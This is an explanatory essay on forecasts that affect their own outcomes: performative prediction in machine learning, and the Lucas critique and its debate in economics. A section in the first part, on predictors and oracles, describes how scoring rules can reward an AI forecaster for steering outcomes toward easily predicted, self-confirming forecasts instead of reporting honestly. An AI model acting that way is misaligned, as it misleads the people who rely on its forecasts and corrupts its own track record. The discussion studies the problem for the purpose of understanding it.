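# Predicting Passive and Reactive Systems: The Lucas Critique and Forecasters That Influence What They Forecast

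## Passive systems, reactive systems and forecasts that affect outcomes

People sometimes hear a forecast, act on it, and change the event it predicted. Statisticians usually assume that a forecast has no such effect, which is correct for many subjects. Whether a forecast affects the outcome matters in machine learning because engineers train most predictors on records those predictors could not have affected, then deploy them among people who read the output and respond to it.

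Solar eclipses are a clear example of a passive system. NASA's *Future Eclipse Paths on the Internet* (2002) offered computed paths for all central eclipses (roughly, those in which the axis of the Moon's shadow strikes the Earth) from 1991 through 2030. For one of these eclipses, NASA's *August 12, 2026* listed when totality would begin in different cities, including 5:48 p.m. in Reykjavík and 8:28 p.m. in León. Any number of people could plan holidays around those times without changing the Moon's orbit.

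People's expectations about a bank can change what happens to it. In *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*, the sociologist Robert Merton (1948) gave an imaginary example. In 1932 the Last National Bank is solvent, with much of its money in liquid form. A rumour spreads that it cannot pay. Depositors queue to withdraw their savings, the queue alarms other depositors, and within two days the bank cannot pay. Merton reserved the term "self-fulfilling prophecy" for an initially false belief that leads to behaviour that makes it true. He contrasted this with astronomy, where predictions about Halley's comet do not affect its orbit.

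Real banks were sturdier than Merton's. Correia, Luck and Verner (2026), in *Bank Runs With and Without Bank Failure*, used language models to search historical newspapers and found 3,984 runs on individual American banks between 1863 and 1934. A run raised a bank's probability of failing that year by 38 percentage points. But among national banks, they also identified 53 runs that the newspapers blamed on misinformation or confusion rather than on the state of the bank or the economy. Only 11% of those ended in failure, and the banks that failed were already weak or fraudulent. The best-known recent case, Silicon Valley Bank, has also become less clear. PYMNTS's *Fed's Bowman Challenges Social Media Story Behind SVB Collapse* (2026) reports that Michelle Bowman of the Federal Reserve challenged the popular account of the bank's collapse. So an announcement can cause a run far more easily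 than a failure, even at the same bank.

A system is passive if its behaviour does not depend on forecasts about it, and reactive if its behaviour changes in response to those forecasts or to actions based on them. (*A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* applies "passive" to an AI whose output does not influence its environment, rather than to the thing the AI predicts.) Perdomo (2025) points out in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* that climate forecasts shape government policies that affect later weather. This makes the atmosphere reactive, so Merton's view that only human affairs react to forecasts is a little too simple.

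Whether a forecast affects its outcome also depends on how far ahead it looks and whether it is made public. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, mention Covid-19 forecasters who kept to short horizons, over which new public health measures could have little effect on the numbers. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, take from the economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani the distinction between private predictions, which have no causal power, and public ones, which can alter events. A bank that is reactive when a forecast is published may therefore be passive when the forecast is kept private.

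### The reaction function

Suppose a newspaper prints, each month, a probability p that a certain bank will suffer a run. Readers respond, and the true probability once the number is out is f(p). This map from the announced forecast to the resulting probability is the reaction function. For a passive system f is flat, since the chance is the same whatever the paper prints. A simple reactive case is a sloping line:

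f(p) = 0.1 + 0.5p

If the paper prints zero, the chance of a run is 10%, and every ten points on the printed number add five points to the true one. Suppose also that silence has the same effect as a printed zero. An analyst working in private would then correctly say 10%. Once the paper prints 10%, the chance is 15%. If it corrects itself to 15%, the chance becomes 17.5%, and the paper is still behind. To find a number that survives its own publication, set f(p) equal to p:

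p = 0.1 + 0.5p, so 0.5p = 0.1, and p = 0.2

If the published forecast is 20%, the true chance is also 20%. A forecast p is a fixed point when f(p) = p, where f(p) is the true chance after p is published. For any line f(p) = a + bp with b different from 1, solving this equation gives p = a/(1 − b), which is usable as a forecast when it lies between 0 and 1.

The slope can also be negative. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner give the example of a traffic service whose prediction of a clear road draws enough drivers to fill it. Suppose the chance of a jam is f(p) = 0.9 − 0.8p, where p is the chance announced on a road sign. If the sign announces a 90% chance, so many drivers avoid the road that the true chance drops to 18%. The announced and true chances match only at 50%.

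Machine-learning researchers call prediction performative when the forecast affects the outcome, or the data distribution, on which it will be judged. Their notation varies a little. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) uses f(p) for the forecaster's belief after reporting p. This belief equals the true probability only if the forecaster understands well enough how the report affects the outcome.

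### Predictors, scores and interventions

A sequence predictor takes the part of a sequence that has already appeared and gives a probability to each possible next item. In a language model the items are words or pieces of words. Training commonly uses log loss: after each guess the penalty is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the item that actually came next. A model that gave the right word a probability of one half pays 0.69, and one that gave it one in a hundred pays 4.6. If a word follows some phrase a fraction q of the time, and the model gives it probability p, the average penalty is

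−q log p − (1 − q) log(1 − p)

which is lowest at p = q. Lowering the loss therefore moves the model towards the frequencies in its data. Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, note that predicting each item from the true conditional probabilities is optimal on average under log loss, and under very broad conditions.

The analysis so far treats q as a constant. This is correct for a finished archive, because a model's output today can't change the next word of a sentence printed in 1950. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe an immutable source of data as the standard assumption of machine learning. Hutter states this assumption in *Universal Sequential Decisions in Unknown Environments*: "Prediction means guessing the future, but not influencing it." In Hutter's formalism, the next symbol in a prediction problem depends only on past symbols, while for an acting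 agent it also depends on the agent's own outputs. If f(p) replaces q in the formula above, an honest forecast may no longer receive the lowest penalty.

Log loss belongs to the family of proper scoring rules. A scoring rule assigns a score based on the forecast and the outcome. It is proper if forecasters maximise their expected score by reporting what they believe, provided the report cannot affect the outcome. Suppose a weather forecaster thinks the chance of rain is 70%, and her score is the negative of the squared error (the Brier score with its sign reversed). Her expected score is −0.21 if she reports 70%, but −0.30 if she reports 100% to sound confident. Boeken and colleagues note that a 1956 paper by McCarthy explicitly assumes that the forecast cannot affect the outcome.

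A low barometer reading is evidence of rain, but someone who pushes the needle down by hand learns nothing about the weather. Conditioning treats a value as evidence about its causes, while intervention, written do(x), sets the value and draws no conclusion about its causes. In old records, high forecasts of a bank run may go with actual runs simply because the forecasters had seen the balance sheets. The reaction function instead describes what happens when a newspaper prints the forecast p, whatever its reason for printing it. Boeken and colleagues accordingly define a correct forecast F of an outcome Y by the equation F = P(Y | do(F)). The 53 confused runs are valuable because something other than the bank's condition set them off, which makes them about as close to interventions as a newspaper archive allows. Ortega and colleagues apply the distinction to a model's own outputs, using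 a two-box guessing game to show that a model that treats its own choices as evidence can draw false conclusions from them.

An oracle is an AI system meant only to answer questions or make forecasts. Oesterheld and colleagues describe it as a safety proposal, based on the idea that a system that does not pursue goals autonomously could be safer and still useful. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio defends this approach in an interview with Robert Wiblin. He argues for a "Scientist AI" trained to model what is true, instead of what people would say or rate highly, and he now believes that engineers could turn the same honest predictor into a capable agent.

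A simulator is a model viewed as a learned rule for continuing sequences, which can produce many characters without being any of them. For example, it can continue a complaint in the customer's voice or a letter in the company's voice, depending on the opening text it is given. This description of language models comes from *Simulators*, an essay by the pseudonymous writer janus. According to a passage reproduced in *LessWrong House Style*, the training objective gives models an incentive to reverse-engineer the "physics" of their training text. Whether this physics covers how readers respond to the model's own text is a separate question.

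### Three problems that people run together

Announcing an accurate forecast can make it wrong. The printed 10% above is a mild example. In a more severe one constructed by Boeken and colleagues, policy makers impose social distancing exactly when the forecast probability of many Covid-19 cases exceeds one half, and the distancing works. Any forecast above one half then leads to few cases and any other forecast leads to many, so no forecast is right. This may be a good result, since, as *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) notes, the purpose of predicting an illness in time is often to prevent it. *Price as Focal Point* (2026), on prediction markets, describes a less welcome case in which odds that make an election victory look inevitable keep the favourite's supporters at home. A forecaster doesn't need aims to have this problem; even a roadside sign that forecasts traffic automatically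 from yesterday's counts could have it.

Several different forecasts can also each come true if announced. In a bank-run example from Oesterheld and colleagues, this holds for forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90%, so accuracy alone gives no reason to prefer 10% to 90%. The starting point can determine which one occurs. A program that forecasts runs by repeating last month's frequency across many such banks would stay at 10% or 90% if it started there, though it has no preference and no model of depositors. *Predictors as Agents* expects that a predictor that engineers keep retraining on the consequences of its own forecasts should similarly drift towards the self-confirming forecasts that are simplest for its learning method, without optimising for any of them.

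Such a forecaster's record looks excellent. Merton complained that the prophet will point to events as proof of having been right all along. Perdomo makes the point statistically, noting that someone who sees only the resulting data could conclude that the predictor has no influence and is merely very good. A run of correct forecasts is therefore poor evidence that a system is passive.

A separate problem is that scoring can reward a forecaster for choosing the outcome, even where only one forecast is self-consistent. With f(p) = 0.1 + 0.5p as before, the newspaper's honest forecast of 20% has an average squared error of 0.16. Printing 0% lowers the average to 0.10, although the true chance of a run is then 10% and the forecast is false. The low forecast reassures depositors, which makes runs rarer and the outcome easier to predict, and this gain outweighs the error in the forecast. Oesterheld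 and colleagues prove that such cases exist for every strictly proper scoring rule. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner distinguish between improving a score by learning, which fits the world as it currently is, and by steering, which moves the world to where it is easier to fit.

Steering is accidental unless something compares announcements by the scores they would lead to. A forecaster might do this by reasoning about f, or a training process might do it by trying various announcements on the real public and keeping those that scored well, without any reasoning about depositors. Training on history does not determine which kind of forecaster results. *Underspecification of Oracle AI* calls an oracle "consequence-blind" if it disregards the effects of its answers and "consequence-aware" if it does not, and argues that policies of either kind could fit the same historical records. A forecaster can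 also have an incentive to pick early outputs that make later ones easier to predict. To rule this out, *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) has to assume a myopic model, one that makes each output the best prediction available.

### The loop

*When Predictions Shape Reality* draws the whole process as a cycle, and *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) compresses it into two alternating steps, in which engineers optimise a model and its deployment then shifts the data. The bank example needs a finer division:

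1. Engineers gather data on past banks, their depositors and their runs.
2. They train a predictor, which picks up the balance sheets that tended to precede a run.
3. A newspaper announces the predictor's forecast, p.
4. Depositors react, as do regulators and rival banks.
5. The outcome follows, with probability f(p) and not the probability in the old records.
6. A scoring rule compares p with the outcome.
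7. Engineers retrain the predictor on data that now include that outcome, and it produces the next forecast.

If nobody sees the forecast, nobody reacts to it, and ordinary statistics applies. If the engineers never retrain the predictor on new outcomes, it cannot learn from its own effects, though its forecasts can still go wrong. When they do retrain it, a month in which the newspaper frightened depositors may look the same in the new data as a month in which the bank's loans went bad, unless someone kept a record of what the newspaper printed.

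## The Lucas critique: why relations seen under one policy fail under another

In the 1970s, economists advising governments used statistical models that described the recent past well to predict the effects of policies that no government had yet tried. Robert Lucas (1976), in *Econometric Policy Evaluation*, argued that people would respond to a new policy by changing how they made decisions, so equations estimated under the old policy would no longer describe their behavior. Economists call this argument the Lucas critique.

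### What the large models did

The Dutch economist Jan Tinbergen built the first statistical model of a whole national economy, for the Netherlands, and later built one for the United States. His successors' models grew to hundreds of equations or more. Economists estimated most of the equations by regression, a method that finds the line or curve closest to past data. One equation might relate household spending to income, another business investment to taxes and interest rates, and a group called the wage-price sector related inflation to unemployment. The best-known American examples included the Wharton model and the FRB-MIT-Penn model, which economists at the Federal Reserve and two universities built together.

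Lucas wrote the general form of such a model as

y(t+1) = F(y(t), x(t), θ, e(t))

Here y(t) is the state of the economy in period t, x(t) is whatever comes from outside the model (including taxes and the money supply), e(t) is a random shock, and θ is the list of numbers economists estimate from the data. To forecast, economists entered their best guess of x for the next few quarters. To evaluate a policy, they entered the values of x that the policy would bring about, kept θ the same, and ran the model forward for any number of years.

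The most disputed results concerned the Phillips curve, the observed tendency for unemployment to be low when inflation is high. Milton Friedman and Edmund Phelps argued on theoretical grounds that permanently higher inflation would not permanently lower unemployment. Economists tested this claim by simulating different inflation rates on most of the major models, and all the simulations contradicted it.

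### The argument

Lucas described his essay as an elaboration of a single syllogism. Its first premise is that the equations in an econometric model describe the decision rules of people and firms, who do the best they can in their circumstances. The second is that the best decision rule depends on how the variables relevant to the decision behave. For example, a household's best spending plan depends on whether its income usually recovers after a bad year. A new policy changes how some of these variables behave, so it systematically changes the equations.

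In the notation above, θ depends on the policy. An analyst who changes x but leaves θ alone combines a new policy with behaviour suited to the old one. *Rational Expectations and Policy Evaluation in Macroeconometric Models* describes standard practice in the same way, with analysts changing the policy rule without letting people's expectations respond.

More data would not have solved this problem, because an economist who knew θ exactly the day before a policy change could still have the wrong θ afterwards. Lucas said explicitly that his objection was not about errors in estimating θ.

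Lucas also accepted that the models forecast well, which he explained by the fact that forecasters did not treat θ as fixed. They ignored data from before 1947, kept re-estimating their equations, and adjusted them by hand. If an equation had predicted too high for several quarters, they lowered its constant term by the average error. These habits make sense if θ drifts. Thomas Cooley and Edward Prescott had proposed a model in which θ takes a small random step each period. A forecaster who keeps adjusting to such steps can be accurate about the next quarter, but uncertainty grows without limit as the forecast looks further ahead. Good quarterly forecasts are therefore weak evidence that a model can predict the effects of ten years of a new policy.

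Lucas thought that some of this drift came from people adapting to changes in the series they were trying to forecast, but he also mentioned technological change. *The Importance of Social and Government Learning in Ex Ante Policy Evaluation* (2019) puts more weight on other sources, including financial crises and changes in institutions and culture. An equation's failure after a policy change therefore doesn't prove that expectations caused it.

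The syllogism also does not show how much the equations change. Lucas concluded that simulations with these models could "in principle, provide no useful information" about the consequences of alternative policies. His premises do not support a conclusion that strong, because the old equations would still be roughly right if θ moved only slightly. He needed examples to show that the effect could be large.

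### The Phillips curve

One of his examples derives a Phillips curve from what producers know. A producer sees the price in her own market go up. Perhaps customers want more of her product, in which case she should make more of it. Or perhaps all prices are rising, in which case her product is worth no more than before relative to anything else. She can't tell which, so she allows for both and increases production a little. When prices in general rise faster than people expected, many producers make this mistake at once, and total output rises above its trend:

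y = a(π − πᵉ)

Here y is the percentage gap between output and its trend, π is inflation, πᵉ is the inflation people expected, and a is the strength of the response.

Suppose a = 0.5, and inflation has varied randomly around 2% for many years, so everyone expects 2%. Then

y = 0.5(π − 2) = −1 + 0.5π

An economist who ignores expectations and regresses output on inflation will find the line y = −1 + 0.5π. The line fits the data and gives y = 2 when inflation is 6%, so a government that wants output to stay 2% above trend might aim for 6% inflation. At first this works, because people still expect 2%. But once they expect 6%, output averages 0.5(6 − 6) = 0, and the country has three times the inflation with no lasting gain in output. The data now lie around a new line, y = −3 + 0.5π.

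The original line described cause and effect correctly. If the central bank had surprised everyone with 6% inflation for a single year, output would have risen to 2% above trend. A randomised experiment with such surprises would have confirmed the slope of 0.5. So replacing conditioning with intervention isn't enough. A forecaster also has to know whether people will treat the intervention as an isolated event or as a new rule.

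Suppose next that inflation is persistent, so that a high year tends to follow a high year:

π(t) = 2(1 − r) + rπ(t−1) + a random shock

The number r, between 0 and 1, measures how much of this year's departure from 2% carries over into the next. People who understand this expect inflation of 2(1 − r) + rπ(t−1). Substituting their expectation into the output equation gives

y(t) = aπ(t) − arπ(t−1) − 2a(1 − r)

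Last year's inflation now has a coefficient of −ar. With a = 0.5 and r = 0.5, this is −0.25. If the central bank becomes slower to bring inflation back to 2% and r rises to 0.9, the coefficient becomes −0.45, even though producers have the same skills, costs and preferences as before. The coefficient changes because it depends on both a, which describes producers, and r, which describes the central bank, and the regression estimates only their product.

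Economists who tested Friedman and Phelps in this way usually added up the coefficients on current and past inflation to find the "long-run" effect. Here the sum is a(1 − r), which is positive whenever r is less than 1. They would therefore have found a lasting trade-off in an economy that had none.

| Persistence, r | Equation found in the data | Output gap it gives at a steady 6% inflation | Average gap once people expect 6% |
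|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | y = −1 + 0.5π(t) | 2% | 0 |
| 0.5 | y = −0.5 + 0.5π(t) − 0.25π(t−1) | 1% | 0 |
| 0.9 | y = −0.1 + 0.5π(t) − 0.45π(t−1) | 0.2% | 0 |

An economist who estimated the last equation would get nearly the right answer for the wrong reason. The apparent trade-off has almost disappeared only because inflation has become more persistent.

Each equation in the table is a reduced form, a relation between observed variables that does not separate the mechanisms behind it. While r stays the same, the reduced form fits exactly as well as the original equation, which includes expectations. Thomas Sargent made a related point in 1976: two reduced forms can have identical errors under the policy in force and differ only in which one still holds after the policy changes, so checking them against the old data cannot separate them. *Seventy Years of Identifying the Phillips Curve and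 the Policy Rule* (Vansteenberghe, 2026) calls this the sharpest statement of what the critique rules out.

Policy also changes a, the producers' own response. In Lucas's model, a depends on how much of the variation in a producer's price comes from her own market and how much from prices in general. If the two are equally variable, she treats half of any surprise as news about her own market. If an erratic policy triples the variance of general prices, that fraction falls to a quarter, and a falls by half. In a comparison of countries published in 1973, Lucas found that output responded more strongly where prices had been stable.

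### A tax credit that firms expect to end

Lucas's example from business investment shows how large the error can be. Robert Hall and Dale Jorgenson had estimated how tax policy affects firms' purchases of equipment, including the effect of an investment tax credit introduced in 1962, which let firms deduct part of the cost of new equipment from their tax bills. They implicitly assumed that firms expected any tax change to be permanent. But a government that wants to fight a recession makes the credit temporary so that firms will buy now rather than later.

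Suppose a machine costs $100 and loses 15% of its value each year, and the interest rate is 14%. Lucas took both rates from Hall and Jorgenson. Without a credit, owning the machine for a year costs a firm $14 in interest and $15 in lost value, or $29 in total. A permanent 10% credit lowers the machine's price to $90 and the yearly cost to $26.10, a saving of $2.90.

Now suppose the credit is available every second year, and firms know it. A firm that buys in a credit year pays $90, plus $12.60 in interest. A year later a new machine costs $100, so the used one is worth $85, and the year's use has cost the firm $17.60. In a year without the credit, the firm would pay $100 plus $14 in interest and own a machine worth $76.50 when the credit returned, so a year's use would cost $37.50. The difference between the two years is $19.90, nearly seven times the $2.90 saving from a permanent credit.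 Investment differs by the same multiple, because in this model the amount of equipment firms want changes in proportion to its yearly cost.

A credit that comes and goes every other year is an extreme case. When Lucas assumed instead that the credit was absent for five years on average and then lasted one, the ratio was about 4.5. He noted that it would probably be somewhat smaller if firms took longer than a year to adjust their equipment. Even so, the old method could be wrong by a factor of several about the policy whose effects governments most wanted to estimate.

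Lucas used household spending to show that the old equations can fail as soon as policy changes, although some economists hoped people would adapt slowly enough to keep the equations usable for a few quarters. In Friedman's account, households base their spending on the income they expect over the long run. If a government announces a temporary income tax surcharge, their take-home pay falls at once but their spending falls much less, so the fraction of take-home pay they spend jumps immediately.

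### Guards at Fort Knox

No one has ever robbed Fort Knox, where the United States government keeps much of its gold. Suppose an analyst regresses the number of robberies each year on the number of guards. The number of guards varies but the number of robberies is always zero, so the estimated effect of guards is zero. If the government believed this and sent the guards home, thieves would soon notice and try to rob it. There have been no robberies because the guards make thieves expect to fail.

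The Fort Knox example combines two problems. First, the data include no year without guards, so the analyst is extrapolating. This mistake doesn't depend on expectations, since an analyst could also make it about a flood barrier that no river has ever topped. Second, thieves, unlike rivers, respond to what they believe about the guards. If the guards secretly stayed at home for one night, probably nothing would happen, whereas lowering the flood barrier is just as dangerous in secret as in public. The secret night off is like the single year of surprise inflation, because behaviour still reflects the old policy in both cases. A test of this kind would therefore make the old relation look sound.

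The Lucas critique differs from Goodhart's law, though people often confuse them. Charles Goodhart, an economist at the Bank of England, observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to break down when officials rely on it for control. For example, when a government ranks schools by exam results, teachers drill pupils for the exam, and the results become a worse measure of what pupils know. The Lucas critique is about predicting a policy's effects, and it applies even if nobody sets a target or games a measure. The firms that wait for a tax credit are buying machines when they are cheapest. The Phillips curve is an example of both, because governments relied on it for control and people's expectations then changed.

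### Frisch and Haavelmo on autonomy

Economists had known since at least the 1930s that relations in their data might not last. In 1938 the Norwegian economist Ragnar Frisch distinguished statistical relations from theoretical ones in a memorandum for a conference in Cambridge on Tinbergen's models. Trygve Haavelmo, whom Bjerkholt and Dupont-Kieffer's *Ragnar Frisch and the Probability Approach* describes as Frisch's student and assistant, took the term "autonomy" and many related ideas from the memorandum.

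Haavelmo (1944), in *The Degree of Permanence of Economic Laws*, explained autonomy with a car. Someone who drives on a flat, dry road can measure how the car's top speed depends on the pressure on the accelerator. These measurements may be very accurate, and may be all the driver needs to hold a chosen speed. But the driver learns nothing from them about how the engine works. The relation has little autonomy, because it may fail as soon as any part of the car changes. The laws of friction and thermodynamics have a great deal of autonomy, because each describes one part of the mechanism and holds whatever happens in the others.

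He then gave a more formal version. Suppose several equations, each describing one mechanism, together determine a set of economic variables. An economist can solve them to express each variable directly in terms of conditions outside the system. The solved equations describe the data just as well as the originals. If one mechanism changes, its equation changes and the other original equations still hold, but in general the whole solved system changes. Haavelmo called a relation derived by combining others in this way "confluent". The Phillips curves in the table are confluent because each combines the producers' equation with the central bank's rule, so a change in the rule is enough to break it.

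Haavelmo distinguished a relation's autonomy, meaning the range of possible changes it would survive, from its persistence, which depends on the changes that actually happen. The relation between a car's accelerator and its speed could hold for years if nobody altered the car. A long record of success can therefore mean that a relation is robust, or only that the changes that would break it haven't happened yet. He did not think mathematics could show which relations are autonomous, because an economist can derive endless confluent systems from any original one. He wrote that finding autonomous relations "is an art" that takes intuition and factual knowledge.

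He described most economic data as the product of "passive observation", meaning records of what people and firms did without an experiment. "Passive" here describes how economists obtain the data. Depositors and firms are reactive even when an economist only watches them.

### Marschak on when a forecaster needs structure

Jacob Marschak had directed research at the Cowles Commission, a group of economists and statisticians. *Causal Parameters and Policy Analysis in Economics* (Heckman, 1999) discusses them as pioneers in forecasting the effects of policies never previously tried. In a 1953 chapter, "Economic Measurements for Policy and Prediction", Marschak argued that what a decision maker needs to know depends on the decision, and that some forecasts need no knowledge of structure.

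His example was a monopolist who pays a tax on each unit sold. Some invented numbers show how it works. Suppose that customers will buy q units if the price is 10 − q, that production costs nothing, and that the tax is t per unit. The firm's profit is (10 − q − t)q, which is largest when

q = 5 − 0.5t

If the tax has always been 2, the firm has always sold 4 units. As long as the tax stays at 2, a forecaster can correctly predict next year's sales from past sales alone. They don't need to know the demand curve, why firms do what they do, or even that the tax exists. Past sales already reflect all these things, and none of them is about to change.

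Suppose instead that the tax has varied between 1 and 3 for reasons unrelated to demand. A regression will recover the line q = 5 − 0.5t, which correctly gives sales of 3.75 at a tax of 2.5. The forecaster still needs no theory, because the past tax changes were of the same kind as the coming one.

If the tax has never varied, the data cannot show how raising it to 4 would affect sales. Someone with structural knowledge, in this case the demand curve and the fact that the firm maximises its profit, can still work out that sales will fall to 3.

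The same knowledge is necessary, even with varied data, when the government introduces a new kind of policy. Suppose it keeps the tax at 2 and forbids any price above 4. The demand curve still holds, so customers want 6 units at a price of 4, and the firm sells all 6 because it still earns 2 on each after tax. The regression line still predicts 4 units because it doesn't include the price limit.

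Statistical forecasts can therefore still be useful despite the Lucas critique, and a structural model is not always better. *Econometrics For Decision Making* (2019) notes that Marschak distinguished "meteorological" from "engineering" inference, and that Haavelmo similarly contrasted astronomy with planning. *High-dimensional forecasting with known knowns and known unknowns* (2024) questions whether one model should serve for both forecasting and setting policy, since a policy model may need to be quite large while a forecasting model can be small. *Comparing IV with Structural Models* (Heckman and Urzua, 2009) describes "Marschak's Maxim" as the principle of choosing estimation methods by whether they can answer a well-posed economic problem with minimal assumptions.

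The condition that policy stays the same is easy to overlook when the forecast is public. If nobody published forecasts of bank runs while the data accumulated, publishing the first one changes the conditions, even if laws and interest rates stay the same. Marschak's reasoning applies to a published forecast only if people were already responding to similar forecasts during the period the data cover. The same condition applies to learned models.

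### What Lucas added

Lucas wrote that earlier economists had anticipated most of his criticisms, and he named Marschak and Tinbergen in a footnote. Economists had not forgotten the older ideas. In a 1960s discussion recorded in *Study week on the econometric approach to development planning*, Tjalling Koopmans complained that a colleague's summary had left out the autonomy of individual equations.

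Lucas changed which equations economists could regard as autonomous. Haavelmo described economic theory as resting on "fundamental behavioristic relations" that govern decisions to produce and consume, and the builders of the large models likewise treated their equations for consumption and investment as stable descriptions of behaviour. Lucas showed that these equations were confluent too, because a household's spending depends on its tastes and on its forecast of its income, and that forecast depends on policy.

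He could also calculate the change, at least in simple cases. John Muth had proposed the assumption of rational expectations, under which people's expectations match the true probabilities. An economist who knows the new policy rule can then work out what people will expect and therefore how they will behave. The calculations for the tax credit depend on this assumption. The old equations will fail even without it, as long as people's expectations respond to policy in some way. Critics who doubt that people are so well informed can therefore dispute the numbers, but they still have to explain why behaviour would stay the same.

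Lucas thought that if a government acts without a pattern, or without announcing one, people will learn about the change gradually, and economists cannot predict how their behaviour will shift in the meantime. He thought prediction is most likely to succeed when the government follows a stable rule that the public understands. Policy makers who want to forecast how citizens will respond, he concluded, "must take the latter into their confidence". Economists have since disagreed about how often the Lucas critique matters in practice and whether they can find relations that hold when policy changes.

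## The debate over structure that survives a change of policy

Few economists disputed Lucas's logic, but there was disagreement about whether the old equations needed replacing and what should replace them. Predicting the effects of a new policy requires policy-invariant structure, meaning relations or parameters that stay the same under a stated class of policy changes. Many economists looked for it in households' tastes and firms' technology.

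### Deep parameters

A household changes its spending rule when its expected income changes, but it presumably keeps the same preference for spending now over later. Economists call the numbers that describe tastes and technology "deep parameters". In a dynamic stochastic general equilibrium (DSGE) model, they start from these numbers, add a policy rule, and calculate what households and firms would do if they understood the rule. To evaluate another policy, they change the rule and repeat the calculation.

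McKay and Wolf (2023), in *What Can Time-Series Regressions Tell Us About Policy Counterfactuals?*, use a standard small model of this kind. Without its random shocks it reads

y(t) = y(t+1) − (1/γ)(i(t) − π(t+1))

π(t) = κy(t) + βπ(t+1)

i(t) = φπ(t)

Here y is output, π is inflation and i is the interest rate, all measured as departures from their normal levels. The values for t+1 are the ones people expect. In the first equation, households spend less today when the interest rate is high relative to expected inflation, and γ measures how reluctant they are to shift spending from one period to another. In the second, firms raise prices faster when output is high or when they expect inflation. The third is the central bank's rule. If the bank becomes tougher on inflation, φ rises while γ, κ and β stay the same. People's expectations change too, because the solution for y(t+1) and π(t+1)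 depends on φ.

κ is probably not deep. *The Lucas Critique and the Stability of Empirical Models* (Lubik and Surico, 2006) uses nearly the same model, in which κ reflects the assumption that each firm has a fixed probability of being able to reset its price each period, however long it has already waited. A restaurant that keeps its menu prices unchanged for a year loses about 2% of their real value when inflation is 2%, but 29% when inflation is 40%, and few owners would wait that long at the higher rate. The fixed probability therefore stands in for a decision rule, which a large enough change of policy would alter.

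Money raises a similar problem. Many models treat it as something households enjoy, because its real use, making purchases easier, is hard to model. A change in how people pay for things would then look like a change in their tastes. Charles Plosser, a key figure in an earlier generation of such models, complained in 2012 that the newer ones were themselves subject to the Lucas critique.

Some evidence also counts against the deep-parameter approach as economists have practised it. In 1999 Estrella and Fuhrer, at the Federal Reserve Banks of New York and Boston, tested how stable different models were when monetary policy changed. Some then-recent forward-looking models, in which people optimise and anticipate the future, appeared less stable than backward-looking models, which relied on past values and fitted the data better. Deriving an equation from an optimisation problem does not make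 it invariant to policy changes. This doesn't refute Lucas, since a model can include expectations and still describe them badly.

Even an invariant parameter may leave no trace in the data. Sims (1980), in *Macroeconomics and Reality*, gave the example of a firm that must hire one period before production and finds it costly to change its workforce. If demand fluctuates unpredictably around a constant average, the firm's best forecast is always that average, so it always hires the same number of workers. An economist could not learn from any amount of this data how the firm would respond to a boom it expected. The effect of a new policy that made booms predictable would therefore depend on a part of the firm's technology that cannot be estimated from the old data.

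### Hurwicz's relative definition

Leonid Hurwicz proposed a more modest idea of structure in 1962. As Sims reports his definition, a relation is structural if it stays the same under a certain class of interventions, so calling an equation structural makes sense only if one says which interventions one means.

The earlier road sign example, with f(p) = 0.9 − 0.8p, shows why. Drivers are used to an accurate sign, so when a fault makes it show a 90% chance of a jam one morning, they respond as usual and the actual chance falls to 18%.

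Suppose the road authority likes the result and decides to show 90% every day. After a few weeks drivers notice that the number never changes and start ignoring it. The chance of a jam returns to what it would be with no sign, perhaps 60%, and the old formula is wrong. The road has not changed, and a given number of cars still produces a jam as often as before.

Now suppose the authority still posts numbers honestly on the sign but adds a lane. The old formula fails again, for the opposite reason. Drivers respond to any given number as they did before, at least at first, but it takes more cars to cause a jam.

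So drivers' response to the sign is structural with respect to a new lane but not to a policy of exaggeration. The reverse is true of the relation between traffic and jams, and neither is more fundamental than the other. Because the formula f combines them, it survives neither change, only the occasional fault.

The definition can cover equations that economists would otherwise dismiss as reduced forms. Sims argued that an equation like the one linking sales to a varying tax in Marschak's example is itself structural with respect to further changes in that tax. He also credited Daniel McFadden with treating a type of demand equation as structural with respect to interventions that add or remove products available to buyers.

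Economists cannot tell from Hurwicz's definition which class a coming intervention belongs to. A false 90% on the sign is a fault or a policy depending on how drivers interpret it, and they may disagree or change their minds. The authority would need a theory of drivers' beliefs to know when its formula would stop working, and this is much the same theory that Lucas said the large models lacked. Economists who use the definition must at least state what they are assuming.

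### Sims's defence of reduced forms

According to Sims (1982) in *Policy Analysis with Econometric Models*, many academic economists by the early 1980s considered projecting the effects of several policies and picking the best a discredited method. They thought economists should compare permanent rules instead. Sims later recalled in *Monetary Policy Models* that many of them had considered the month-to-month work of monetary policy trivial or irrelevant.

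He answered that policy makers spend most of their time carrying out a policy that people already expect. A central bank might, for example, aim to keep prices stable. Announcing that aim once is simpler than publishing a formula that gives the interest rate for every possible history of the economy. Such a formula would be complicated and soon out of date, because disturbances come from many sources and the bank's understanding of them keeps changing. Once the aim is known, the bank can use a reduced-form model each month to project what would happen under several interest-rate paths, and choose the path that keeps prices steadiest. The model stays accurate because the bank was already setting rates this way during the period the data cover.

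For this work, Sims preferred vector autoregressions, in which an economist predicts each variable from recent values of all the variables and makes few claims about mechanisms. He did not trust the claims made by builders of large models. They might assume, for example, that the weather in Brazil affects the supply of coffee but not Americans' demand for it. But Americans who read about a Brazilian frost may stock up before the price rises, so the weather affects demand as well. Sims called such assumptions incredible, though he added that even false ones can improve a large model's forecasts, because they reduce the number of coefficients to estimate from limited data.

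Sims's 1982 paper went further, arguing that true changes of rule are rare and that the public is right to doubt announcements of them. Brookings Papers on Economic Activity's *Editors' Summary* (1982) gives his reasons. In a democracy, policy comes out of a struggle among many people, so nobody can promise that a rule will last. A government may also gain by announcing a rule and again by breaking it, as when it restrains wage demands by promising low inflation and then sharply increases spending. And sensible policy makers learn gradually, so even their sincere changes tend to be slow. People's expectations therefore drift, and the equations drift with them, much as they do when technology changes. Sims concluded that the Lucas critique was "a cautionary footnote" to the analysis of policy with econometric models.

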